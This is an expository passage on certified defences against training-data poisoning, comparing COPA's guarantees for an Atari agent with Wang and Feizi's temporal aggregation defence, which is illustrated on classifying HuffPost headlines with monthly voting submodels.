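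They report that on Freeway the agent keeps at least half its reward with 7.17% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Of 976 trajectories, 7.17% is 70, but 0.008% is less than one. The COPA figure must therefore come from a larger dataset, and the ratio between the percentages greatly exaggerates the difference. COPA also certifies the reward of one particular game, and only for its first 400 steps, because the number of possible continuations it must search grows exponentially.

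### Counting time instead of samples

An attacker who can post one poisoned sample can often post thousands. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), therefore set no limit on the number of samples and limit the attack in time instead. They use two measures:

- Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began.
- Duration is the time between the first and last poisoned samples.

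The temporal aggregation defence suits a model that the defender updates regularly. Each month, the defender trains one new submodel on the latest data, and the most recent submodels vote. If each submodel uses only one month of data, an attack that began eight months ago can affect only the newest eight submodels.

Suppose 24 monthly submodels classify a news headline, and 18 vote for politics and six for world news. The newest eight favour politics by five to three, and the older 16 by 13 to three. If an attack that began within the last eight months turns all eight of the newest votes to world news, politics still wins by 13 to 11. If the attacker could choose any eight submodels, changing eight politics votes would let world news win by 14 to 10. The defender can use the dates to get a stronger guarantee from the same votes because they show which submodels the attacker could have reached.

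To certify against an attack with a duration of $\tau$ months, the defender checks every run of $\tau$ consecutive months, because the attack may have happened at any time. If each submodel trains on the last $n$ months, the attack can affect $\tau + n - 1$ submodels. With $n = 12$, even a one-month attack could affect 12 of the 24 submodels.

Wang and Feizi tested this by classifying 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 submodels, each trained on one month of headlines, a sizable share of predictions were safe against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. An attacker could falsify every headline in a six-month attack, which is about 16,000 headlines at the average of 2,703 a month.

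This kind of guarantee would also suit the suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport. Both suspicious readings came in April, so a certificate for a duration of one month would cover them, including any training labels from the same thermometer. It would not cover a false reading in the test input.

#### What the dates have to guarantee

The proof assumes that an attacker cannot give a poisoned sample a date outside the period of the attack. The attacker may still choose when to post, or block somebody else's upload and reinsert it later. Wang and Feizi suggest taking the date from a company's own records, from the publication date on a third-party site or from when the defender first saw the sample.

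The defender's own record of when they downloaded a page is much harder to falsify than the date on the page, which the site's owner can set to anything. The defender also has to use the download date rather than the date of a published list of image addresses, because someone who buys an expired domain can put a new picture at an old address.

Old submodels can also reduce accuracy when the news changes. Training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month cut accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, though it raised accuracy on travel from 52% to 62%. If the site introduces a new category, submodels trained on earlier data cannot vote for it. This defence cannot distinguish a real change in the news from a recent attack, so making it withstand longer attacks also makes it adapt more slowly.

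Neither time limit stops a patient attacker, who can reach all 24 submodels with 24 samples by planting one poisoned headline a month for two years. Wang and Feizi note that the same vote also gives a per-sample guarantee, but its radius cannot exceed 12 with 24 submodels.
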